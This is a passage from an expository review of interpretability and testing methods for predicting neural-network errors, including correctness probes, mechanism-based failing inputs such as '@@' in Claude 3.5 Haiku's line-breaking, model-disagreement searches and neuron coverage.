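Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts. The largest gain in the table was on Chinese names, which had reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. Its score on these names may be higher than a tester could achieve without labels, because the paper allows the name's expected position to be taken from either the model's answer or the input. Taking it from the input reveals the correct answer.

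Scores on ordinary inputs predicted poorly which method would work better on unfamiliar ones. On PriceTag questions in dollars, the correctness probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. When lira signs replaced the dollar signs, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856.

The gains on MMLU and UnlearnHP were small or absent. With the MMLU options renamed from A, B, C and D to Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, the correctness probe did best, scoring 0.784. MMLU questions have little in common except their format, and the located variable records which option the model has chosen but not whether its legal reasoning or algebra was correct.

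On UnlearnHP, the lead of 0.772 over 0.739 for reworded prompts is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Confidence was the best predictor on longer passages, but only in a version that nobody would have chosen in advance. That version scored 0.491 on reworded prompts, about the same as guessing. The version that did best on ordinary inputs scored 0.626 on the longer passages.

A more detailed RAVEL experiment shows when counterfactual simulation is worth the extra work. Each prompt contained two worked examples, both using cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model was still 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93, but the best confidence score was only 0.74. The table above includes the Suriname scores. The paper's summary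 pairs them with an accuracy of 78%, but its detailed results give that figure for Panama.

There is little evidence about larger models. On ordinary RAVEL inputs, counterfactual simulation also beat confidence in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, by 0.877 to 0.649. The researchers did not test it on a 70-billion-parameter model because that would have taken too much computation. Current leading models are much more capable than any of these.

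### Why a variable in use should survive a shift

A correctness probe can use anything that tends to accompany a right answer. If a model's mistakes on dollar prices mostly involve decimals, for example, the probe may learn to look for decimals. With lira signs, the model may also fail on whole numbers, and the probe will rate those wrong answers as correct. The intermediate variable L is a better indicator because the model's usual method depends on it. If anything, such as the lira sign, prevents the model from computing L, that method no longer works.

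Huang and colleagues found support for this when they compared features from different places in the network. Many features predicted correctness on ordinary inputs, but only a few still did on unfamiliar ones, and those were largely the features that affected the model's answers. A feature may not need to affect the answers to predict whether they are correct, as Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) argued from similar bracket models in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

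Locating the variable isn't enough to predict errors reliably on unfamiliar inputs. A correctness probe trained on the located PriceTag variables scored 0.955 with dollar signs but 0.693 with lira signs. The probe still learned what right and wrong answers look like from ordinary inputs. Counterfactual simulation, which checks whether the rest of the network can use the variable to produce the expected answer, carried over better.

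An intermediate variable is a poor predictor of errors if the model computes it easily and makes its mistake later. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but only weakly predicted whether it was correct. They think the model computes these activations whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest choosing the location that better predicts correctness when two locations have similar interchange intervention accuracy.

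The method can also miss an error when the model computes a wrong value and encodes it clearly. If the model clearly encodes a Canadian city's country as the United States, inserting that variable into verified runs will produce "United States" nearly every time. This matches the model's own answer, so the wrong answer gets a high score. The high AUROC on RAVEL suggests that such errors were uncommon there, but they could be more frequent on subjects where the training text repeats a popular mistake.

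Value probing did worse than counterfactual simulation on most tasks, possibly in part because it uses a linear classifier. A linear classifier usually becomes more confident as activations move further from the boundary between two values, so it can give a high score to activations unlike any in the verified set.

### Whether correctness probes transfer between datasets

The shifts above left the task unchanged. A probe that also worked on new tasks would save a lot of labelling, and several groups have looked for one. Some trained correctness probes, and others trained truthfulness probes, which predict whether a statement shown to the model is true.

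Correctness probes transfer best between similar tasks. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested them on a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Probes trained on either of two mathematics datasets worked well on the other, but probes trained on logical reasoning did not reliably transfer to mathematics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports that probes failed to transfer reliably between markedly different tasks. Probes trained separately on each task had little similarity, and when restricted to a few features, they used mostly different ones. Combining several probes did not make transfer reliable either.

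A probe can rank new examples backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truthfulness probes on simple statements without the word "not" and tested them on negated versions. Probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated statements, meaning they almost always rated a false statement as more likely to be true than a true one. A probe would fail like this if it had only learned which words belong together, since "Paris is not in France" still pairs a city with the right country. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. The layer 4 probes were already nearly perfect on the original statements, so testing them only in-distribution would not have revealed the failure.

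*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a milder reversal in Llama-3.3-70B. All its probes scored above 0.95 on data like their training data, but one trained on a particular form of lying scored about 0.28 on five other kinds of true and false statements. Reversing its ranking would raise that to about 0.72, but a tester would need some labels to know to reverse it. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. This shows that one direction can work for all these datasets, but not that it would work on a dataset left out of training.

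Training a probe on varied subjects seems to help it transfer. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on word definitions transferred better than one trained on the locations of cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU questions.

Counterfactual simulation is also hard to transfer to new tasks. L and U only make sense for questions about bounds, so each new task needs a new description and a new search. Huang and colleagues used descriptions that earlier researchers had proposed and tested. They suggest that automated tools could supply new ones, and that even a partial description can be useful. DAS also assumes that a variable is represented linearly in the activations, which is not always true.

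### Ranking inputs before anyone labels them

Before using any of these scores to build a test set, a tester should compare them with a simple baseline in which another language model reads each question and answer and judges whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues did not include this baseline, and a stronger model would probably judge very well on questions as easy as theirs.

Access to a model's activations does not always improve predictions of its behaviour. In a related 2026 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a language model used a transcript to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. Some versions also had tools for reading the other model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, but none of them did better than the version that had only the transcript.

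If a score beats the alternatives, the tester can use it to decide which inputs to label first. Suppose she has 1,000 unlabelled questions, the model gets 10% of them wrong, and she can label only 100. A random 100 would contain about ten errors. The table shows how many she would find by labelling the 100 with the lowest scores, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread. The two AUROC values are for confidence and counterfactual simulation with the examples from Suriname.

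| How she chooses 100 questions | Errors found |
|---|---|
| At random | 10 |
| Lowest scores, AUROC 0.74 | 30 |
| Lowest scores, AUROC 0.93 | 63 |

When errors are rarer, more of the labelling goes to correct answers. If the model were wrong on only 2% of the questions, the better score would still find about 15 of the 20 errors, but the other 85 labels would go to correct answers. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so AUROCs from balanced test sets can't be used to tell what share of the labels would go to correct answers. The tester also can't estimate the model's overall accuracy from the selected questions, because she chose ones the model was likely to get wrong.

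*Inside-Out* proposes using the circuits in image transformers in a similar way, but for whole datasets. It derives two measures that need no labels, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterwards.

Counterfactual simulation can also help a tester choose which new inputs to write, because it scores each variable separately. If L is unreliable with lira signs but U is not, the tester should write more lira questions in which the price is below the lower bound, and use the same questions in dollars as controls. If errors are just as common when the price is above the upper bound, that would suggest L is not the problem, since those questions depend on U.

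## Constructing failing inputs from a known internal mechanism

Counterfactual simulation can show which kinds of input are worth testing, but it does not produce a specific input on which the model should fail. Researchers with a fuller account of a model's mechanism have produced such inputs in a few cases. They worked out what would disrupt the mechanism, built an input containing it, and ran the model on it.

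### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. A language model that continues such a document has to predict where each line ends, although its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

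The main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the line must break. In a second version about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46. In the aluminum version, Haiku gives a newline (the character that ends a line) a probability of 0.79.

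The computation has four steps:

1. **Counting characters:** attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last newline.
2. **Measuring the width:** at each newline, a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the newline before it.
3. **Comparing the two:** "boundary heads" attend to the last newline when the current count is slightly below the line width. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and together they indicate how many characters are left.
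4. **Deciding:** later layers compare the characters left with the length of the word the model is about to write.

Each head in the first step attends to the last newline for the first s tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the head's output represents roughly 4s characters while it attends to the newline and 4(s + r) once the newline is out of range. For example, if s = 5 and r = 10, the output represents roughly 20 and then 60 characters. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. A single head gives a crude estimate, but the summed output of five heads in the first layer predicts the true character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

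Several boundary heads are necessary for a similar reason. One of them produces nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, and the others distinguish the two cases.

To check that Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues found the part of its activations that encodes the number of characters and replaced it with the average values for other counts. This changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing that part greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. They did not work out how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

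### A pair of characters that disturbs the count

The counting heads rely on finding a newline, so anything that draws their attention elsewhere should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at what the same heads do in other kinds of text, including the output of Git, a program that records changes to code. Git marks each block of changes with a line such as "@@ -14,30 +31,24", and some code may follow on the same line. In this output, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. That is reasonable there, because a count of the code should start after the marker.

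The researchers reasoned that "@@" might have the same effect in ordinary prose, where it doesn't have that meaning. They inserted it into the aluminum text without changing the line's length. The heads then split their attention between the previous newline and "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

To check whether any strange insertion would do this, they also tried 180 different pairs of characters at the same two positions. Most pairs had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. Half of the pairs repeated one character, as "@@" does, and these were no more disruptive than the mixed pairs. They list seven pairs that disrupted the prediction substantially, including "@@", ">>" and "}}", most of which are used in code or to separate pieces of text. Across the pairs, the effect on the newline's probability correlated with how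 much the pair drew attention away from its usual target.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one of them could change the answer, but if the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative. This is what one would expect if the count restarts at "@@". For example, if a 30-character text has 12 characters after the marker, Haiku should judge it shorter than a 20-character text. With 25 characters after the marker, Haiku should judge it longer. The order of the two options made no difference.

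This evidence is good but narrow. The researchers predicted only one of the seven disruptive pairs in advance, and they compared the 180 pairs on a single text. The shift in attention also correlates with the error but may not cause it. Code symbols may instead cause the error by making the passage look like code, where lines often end for reasons other than width.

### The counting representation in open models

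Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they have to use other models for a replication. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) is a short research note and deserves less weight than a full paper, but it covers five families of open models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where a line ended. It also trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict the number of characters since the last newline. The table gives some of the results.

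| Model | Line breaks predicted | R² of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range over all sizes) | 0.36 (smallest size) |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

Most of the models therefore represent something like Haiku's character count, and in the stronger ones the average activations for successive counts also lie along a smooth curve, as they do in Haiku. But Haiku's count is already accurate after the first two layers, while in the open models the best layer was never one of the first two and was usually between the third and the eleventh.

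A model can fail to break lines correctly even when a probe can read the count from its activations. The probes worked about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger model predicted far more of the breaks. The probe for one Gemma-3 model reached only 0.49, yet every Gemma-3 model T-Tech tested predicted at least 64% of the breaks. A larger model does not always do better, since the largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from how much formatted text the models were trained on.

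The note supports the claim that other models count characters, but T-Tech did not try inserting "@@", so the note doesn't support the claim that the same symbols mislead them.

### Repeating a name

The forecast for indirect object identification, the task of supplying the name that appears only once, came from a mechanism in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced its answers to a circuit of 26 heads. For a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main groups of heads do the following:

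1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit identifies the wrong name by its repetition, which no longer distinguishes the two names if the right one is repeated as well. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of these cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences.

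The control used the same inserted sentence with "John" in place of "Mary". This sentence is equally long and irrelevant, but "Mary" still appears only once. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in only 0.4% of these cases, slightly less often than without any insertion. So adding a sentence does not by itself cause the failures, which depend on the name it repeats.

The size of the effect fits the explanation less well. If the model simply removed every repeated name, it would have no basis for choosing between the two and should be wrong about half the time, but it was still right in more than three-quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences, where the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

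### When the circuit succeeds and the model fails

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues followed this up in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by testing the circuit separately from the rest of GPT-2. They wrote 200 sentences in which the right name appears twice and 200 in which it appears three times. The table shows the average difference between the log probabilities of the right name and the wrong one. Zero means the two are equally likely, and 2.12 means the right name is typically about eight times as likely.

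| Times the right name appears | Circuit alone | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Twice | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| Three times | 3.17 | 1.23 |

Neither the verbal description of the circuit nor the isolated circuit correctly predicts the whole model's behavior. The verbal description implies that the model cannot choose between the names when both appear twice, and might even favor "John" when "Mary" appears three times. The isolated circuit predicts almost no difficulty in either case. The whole model did worse as the repetitions increased, but on average it still favored the correct name. When both names appeared twice, it favored the correct name about 89% of the time.

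The circuit's success was an artefact of how researchers isolate it. To run a circuit alone, they replace the activity on every path outside it with an average. In ordinary sentences, the heads that detect repetition use only the second "John", so the circuit includes the path from that word and omits the paths from other words. When "Mary" is also repeated, the isolated circuit has no path to carry that information, so it keeps suppressing "John" and gets the right answer. In the whole model those paths are intact, and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

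Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit again using the new sentences. They found all the same heads, with extra connections from the added words. The original circuit therefore included the right components, but its connections were complete only for the sentences used to find it. A tester who looked for weaknesses by running only the isolated circuit would have missed this one.

### Long chains of carries

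When a mechanism amounts to an explicit algorithm, we can predict errors more exactly, down to the digits of the wrong answer. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model writes the highest digit first, so it cannot start from the units and carry as people do.

They concluded that the model computes most answer digits from three neighbouring columns:

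- One head adds the two digits in the column itself and keeps the last digit of the sum.
- Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to neither.
- The third checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

The model carries into a column if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to 9 and the one after it sums to 10 or more. This rule works for 45 + 55, where the units carry into a column that sums to 9. But in 445 + 555 the carry has to pass through two such columns, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units column, which is one column further than the rule covers. Quirke and Barez report that the model had a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and a high, erratic loss on sums like 445 + 555. They had made these longer chains of carries more common in training, so rarity alone cannot explain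 the high loss.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives a simpler account of the same one-layer model, in which the model checks only whether the next column reaches 10. Both accounts predict failure on long chains, but they imply different wrong answers, which one can work out by hand.

| Sum | Correct answer | Forecast from one column to the right | Forecast from two columns to the right |
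|---|---|---|---|
| 045 + 046 | 0091 | 0091 | 0091 |
| 045 + 055 | 0100 | 0000 | 0100 |
| 445 + 555 | 1000 | 0900 | 0000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0901 | 0001 |

The published evidence is mixed. Quirke, Neo and Barez give 0901 as the model's answer to 555 + 446, which matches the simpler account. But the earlier paper's low loss on 45 + 55 and the overall accuracy of 99% fit only the two-column account. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time and to exactly 9 in 10% of cases, so the simpler rule would get about 17% of random five-digit sums wrong and the two-column rule about 1.4%. The model may use different rules for different digits, or the 0901 may come from another trained copy. A list of the model's answers to a few hundred long chains would settle the question, but its error rate on them would not.

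If the model failed on long chains only because it had seen too few of them, training on more examples should have fixed the problem. Quirke and colleagues found that more examples sped up training but did not reduce the final loss. Adding a fourth or fifth head to the single layer did not help either. The smallest change that worked was adding a second layer, with three heads in each layer, which suggests that the model was limited by how much it could compute in a single layer.

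With the extra layers and many long carry chains in the training data, 29 of 46 new models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. These models solve sums such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448. Their algorithm classifies each column as carrying, not carrying, or uncertain because its digits sum to 9. It then uses the columns further to the right to resolve the uncertain ones, however long the chain. If the one-layer model fails on an input, that is therefore no reason to expect a transformer that has learned another method to fail on it. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large language models, and they cite work showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining memorised results with estimates of the sum's size.

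### Written labels and pasted patches

Researchers have used the same approach on image models. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text. In 2021, Goh and colleagues described units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that a written word could override the object in the picture, and CLIP did classify an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. The label also hides part of the apple, so the natural control is a blank label of the same size.

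Casper and colleagues used the visual features that sway an image classifier towards a particular class. They chose ordinary pictures containing such a feature and pasted them as patches into other photographs to produce a specific wrong answer. A suitable control is a patch of the same size, in the same place, without the feature. A patch that changes the answer to the class the researchers predicted is stronger evidence than one that only causes some error, because covering part of a photograph can cause many kinds of error.

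### How much a failure supports the explanation

A failing input is weak evidence for an explanation if it would probably have failed even if the explanation were wrong. Let p be the probability of the failure if the explanation is right, and q the probability if it is wrong. Observing the failure multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by p/q. One can estimate q by measuring how often equally unusual inputs fail when chosen without using the explanation.

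In the line-breaking study, seven of about 180 pairs were highly disruptive, so q is roughly 4%. If p is 80%, the failure on "@@" multiplies the odds by about 20. But "@@" is a symbol from code, and most of the 180 pairs may not be. If half of all code symbols disrupted line breaks for some unrelated reason, q would be 50% and the failure would multiply the odds by only 1.6. The name experiment has a tighter control because its failing and control sentences differ only in which of two names they repeat.

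A predicted failure is also evidence only for the part of the explanation needed to predict it. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found the sentences about Mary without knowing the circuit. Guessing that GPT-2 uses repetition as a clue would have been enough, so their result is good evidence that repetition matters but weak evidence for the roles of the 26 heads. Few people would have thought of putting "@@" into a paragraph about metals, so that case is stronger evidence that looking inside the model helps.

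Finding one failure is also modest by the field's own standard. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The addition algorithms come closest to this standard, since each gives an answer for every possible sum. The isolated name circuit falls well short, because adding a few words to the sentence makes predictions based on it wrong.

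An open model such as Gemma-2-9B would allow a stricter test of the "@@" result. A tester could find the heads that attend from one newline to the previous one, then measure how strongly several dozen code symbols draw their attention in one set of documents. She could then use these measurements to predict which symbols will disrupt line breaks in a second set. For each symbol that does disrupt them, she could force the heads' attention back to the newline while leaving the symbol in place. If this restores the correct line break, the shift in attention caused the failure. Otherwise, the symbol must be acting in some other way, perhaps by making the text look like code.

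## Finding inputs on which equally accurate models disagree

Often nobody has worked out a model's mechanism, and testers may not have a list of rules it could be following. They can still collect several models that do equally well on data like the training data, then search for inputs on which the models' answers differ. If a question has one correct answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong.

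Random test inputs rarely reveal differences between equally accurate models. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate on ordinary inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them, because both must be right on at least 90%. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, rarely disagreed on ordinary sentence pairs.

### Choosing an input that splits the candidates

The search looks for the valid input with the most disagreement:

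x* = argmax over x in V of Σ d(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)), summed over all pairs i < j.

Here the f's are the models, d measures how different two answers are, and V is the set of valid inputs, those for which the task has a sensible answer. The simplest d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match.

The same formula works for rules. Suppose a network learned from lists of three increasing numbers, where the correct output was always the last number, such as 7 for "2, 5, 7". At least three rules fit these data.

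| Candidate input | Rule: last number | Rule: largest number | Rule: third number | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6, 1, 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 7, 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 9, 2, 5, 7 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The list "9, 2, 5, 7" is the best choice because each rule predicts a different output for it. If the network outputs 2, all three rules are wrong.

The best input also depends on V. If the network will only receive lists of three numbers, the two longer lists are invalid and "6, 1, 4" is the best input left. It can't separate "last number" from "third number", but the tester doesn't need it to, because the two rules give the same answer on every valid input.

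To find out which of several models is right, she also needs the correct answer, but only for the inputs that the search selects.

For simple classifiers, one can calculate how much models of similar accuracy can disagree on a dataset. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) starts with a baseline classifier and an error tolerance ε. It then searches all classifiers whose training error is within ε of the baseline's for the one that disagrees with the baseline on the most examples. This gives either the exact maximum number of disagreements or upper and lower bounds on it. An exhaustive search is infeasible for large neural networks, so testers use a small collection of models instead.

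### Searching a pool of photographs

The maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *I Am Going MAD*, looks for disagreements in a large pool of unlabelled inputs. They compared 11 ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 photographs from the website Flickr:

1. Run every classifier on every photograph.
2. For each pair of classifiers, keep the photographs on which both are at least 80% confident.
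3. Rank these by how different the two labels are, and take the top 30.
4. Ask people whether each photograph contains what the first classifier named, and whether it contains what the second one named.

To measure how different two labels are, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The distance is the length of the path between the two labels, with links near the top of the hierarchy counting for more. "Fountain" and "church" are about 23 times as far apart as two kinds of water bird. The search therefore gives more weight to serious disagreements than to disagreements between similar species.

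Eleven classifiers make 55 pairs, so five volunteers had to check 1,650 photographs, about 1% of the pool. A larger pool would have required no extra labelling. Exactly one classifier of the pair was right on 53.5% of the photographs, and both were wrong on 13.6%. Both were right on the other 32.9% because the photograph contained two objects, such as guacamole and the mortar holding it.

The competition separated classifiers with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. VGG16BN (73.4%) came ninth, while ResNet34 (73.3%) came last. VGG16BN also beat ResNet101, which has a higher ImageNet accuracy of 77.4%. Overall, though, the competition ranking was close to the ImageNet ranking. Their rank correlation is 0.89 according to the paper, or 0.87 when calculated from the published ranks.

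This ranking depends on extreme cases, so it does not show that VGG16BN would be more accurate than ResNet101 on a random sample of photographs. Wang and colleagues recommend using the competition alongside ordinary accuracy. The selected photographs may be more useful to a tester than the ranking. Some classifiers confidently reported a snorkel in underwater scenes without one, or a basketball on an empty basketball court. Nobody had to think of these shortcuts beforehand, and a tester could use each one to predict errors on new photographs and then check the predictions.

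### Making images that divide two models

A pool contains only inputs that someone has already produced. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead created images on which two classifiers disagree. To make model A see a 7 and model B see a 3, they maximised the score

c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the score is the smallest of 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, which is 0.80. The score is high only if each model is confident of its own digit and rejects the other's.

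The search starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to raise a smoothed version of the score. The researchers accepted an image if its score reached 0.75. Sometimes no image reached that score, which can happen when two models have the same boundary between two digits.

They made images for every pair of nine models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they learned only to map images to labels. Images made for pairs of standard discriminative models usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. Adding pictures of things other than digits to one model's training did not prevent this.

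The model whose answers correlated best with human ratings was generative, meaning it learns what images of each digit look like. An image on which it disagreed with a discriminative model was almost always a recognisable digit, and usually the one the generative model had named. But on the ordinary digits, the discriminative models matched the human ratings better. In a second experiment, with seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a partly generative model did best overall and a purely discriminative one did best on ordinary images.

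### Doing the same with sentences

A program can't adjust words gradually as it can pixels, so *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) replaced them one at a time. The search started with a real eight-word sentence and looked for replacements that made it less probable under one language model but kept it at least as probable as the original under another. It turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is improbable under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA.

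They compared nine models, ranging from simple counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2. One hundred native English speakers saw sentence pairs and chose the sentence they were more likely to encounter. On random pairs of Reddit sentences, the models predicted these choices about equally well, and even the two-word counts did well.

When the researchers chose pairs of real sentences on which two models disagreed, the models differed clearly in how often they agreed with people. For instance, GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as far more probable than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA and all ten people who saw the pair rated the sentence about rust as more probable. The differences were larger with artificial sentences, on which the three weakest models agreed with people less than half the time.

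GPT-2 matched human choices best overall, but when people compared a real sentence with an altered version that it rated at least as probable, they usually chose the real one. The same was true of the other eight models, so all nine assign too much probability to some sentences that people find unnatural. Even a weak second model helped the search find errors in a strong one, because the weak model only has to assign a low probability to a sentence that the strong model rates as probable.

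### Differential testing and neuron coverage

Software engineers used differential testing to find bugs long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They run the same input through several programs that should do the same job and investigate any disagreement between the outputs. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes this as a substitute for a reference answer, which testers of neural networks usually lack.

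In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) adapted the method. Their program takes an unlabelled input on which several networks agree and changes it step by step until one of them gives a different answer. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting. In one case, darkening a picture of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. DeepXplore found thousands of such cases in 15 networks, averaging about one per second on a laptop. Retraining the networks on the inputs it found raised their accuracy by up to 3%.

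DeepXplore also aims to activate as many neurons as possible. It measures this by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues modelled this measure on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Code coverage itself is of little use for neural networks, because a single random input could run all of a network's code while activating less than 10% of its neurons.

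One argument for neuron coverage uses the example of a network that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and that mistakes a clown's face for a car. Ordinary tests would probably not include a clown. But a test set with an ordinary face and a red car would activate both neurons, so it could also reach full coverage without a clown. Neuron coverage can miss this failure because it counts neurons one at a time, while the failure comes from a combination of them.

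Later experiments mostly suggested that neuron coverage is a poor guide to finding faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, studied five networks on four image datasets. They counted each group of similar mistakes as one fault, so that near-duplicates would not inflate the total. In sets of natural images, higher coverage was not correlated with more faults. Earlier studies had found a positive correlation only when the test set included adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network.

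A measure of variety in the images themselves did better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate network to represent each image as a feature vector, made these vectors the rows of a matrix V and calculated the determinant of VVᵀ. For two vectors of length one, the determinant is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.75 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are identical. Test sets with higher determinants tended to reveal more faults, and computing this measure doesn't require running the network under test.

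Other evidence is also mostly negative. *D-Score* (2023) cites studies in which higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) adds that invalid inputs can inflate coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) re-examined an earlier comparison in which searching for coverage had exposed fewer defects than following the gradient towards an error. But they found that retraining a network on the gradient method's inputs did not repair the defects that the coverage method had exposed. The coverage method may therefore find a different kind of defect, even if it finds fewer.

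Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, report a favourable result for a different quantity: how fully the training data cover the range of values each neuron can take. Networks with higher coverage tended to be more accurate on OOD data. This helps a developer choose between networks, but it doesn't show that a test set with high coverage finds more faults.

### Training models to disagree

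Models trained in the same way may all learn the same shortcut, and then no search will find inputs on which they disagree about it. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) deal with this by training models to differ. They illustrate their method, DivDis, with labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, where either the animal or the background is enough to predict the label perfectly.

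DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head must label the training photographs correctly, but the heads must also give different answers on unlabelled photographs from the new setting. The training objective adds up three terms:

Σ (error of head i on labelled data) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ (label imbalance of head i).

The second term, I, is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. The third term stops a head from giving nearly all the new photographs the same label. The λ's set the weight of each term.

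Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that follows the animal and a head that follows the background agree on half of them, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. A head that always gives the opposite answer to the animal head disagrees with it on every photograph but relies on the same feature, and the two heads' mutual information is one bit, the highest possible value.

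After training, the developer labels the few photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow on sand, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The researchers tested DivDis on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Each method used two heads or two models.

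| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two models trained independently | 34.8% |
| The same, with the better one chosen using labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labelling the disputed pictures hardly helped the independent models, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. Independently trained models sometimes learn different rules, as the copies of BERT did, but a tester can't assume they will.

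DivDis was less successful on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. The best rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis also depends on the unlabelled data. If every unlabelled photograph of a cow also shows grass, training on those photographs doesn't push the heads to separate the animal from the background.

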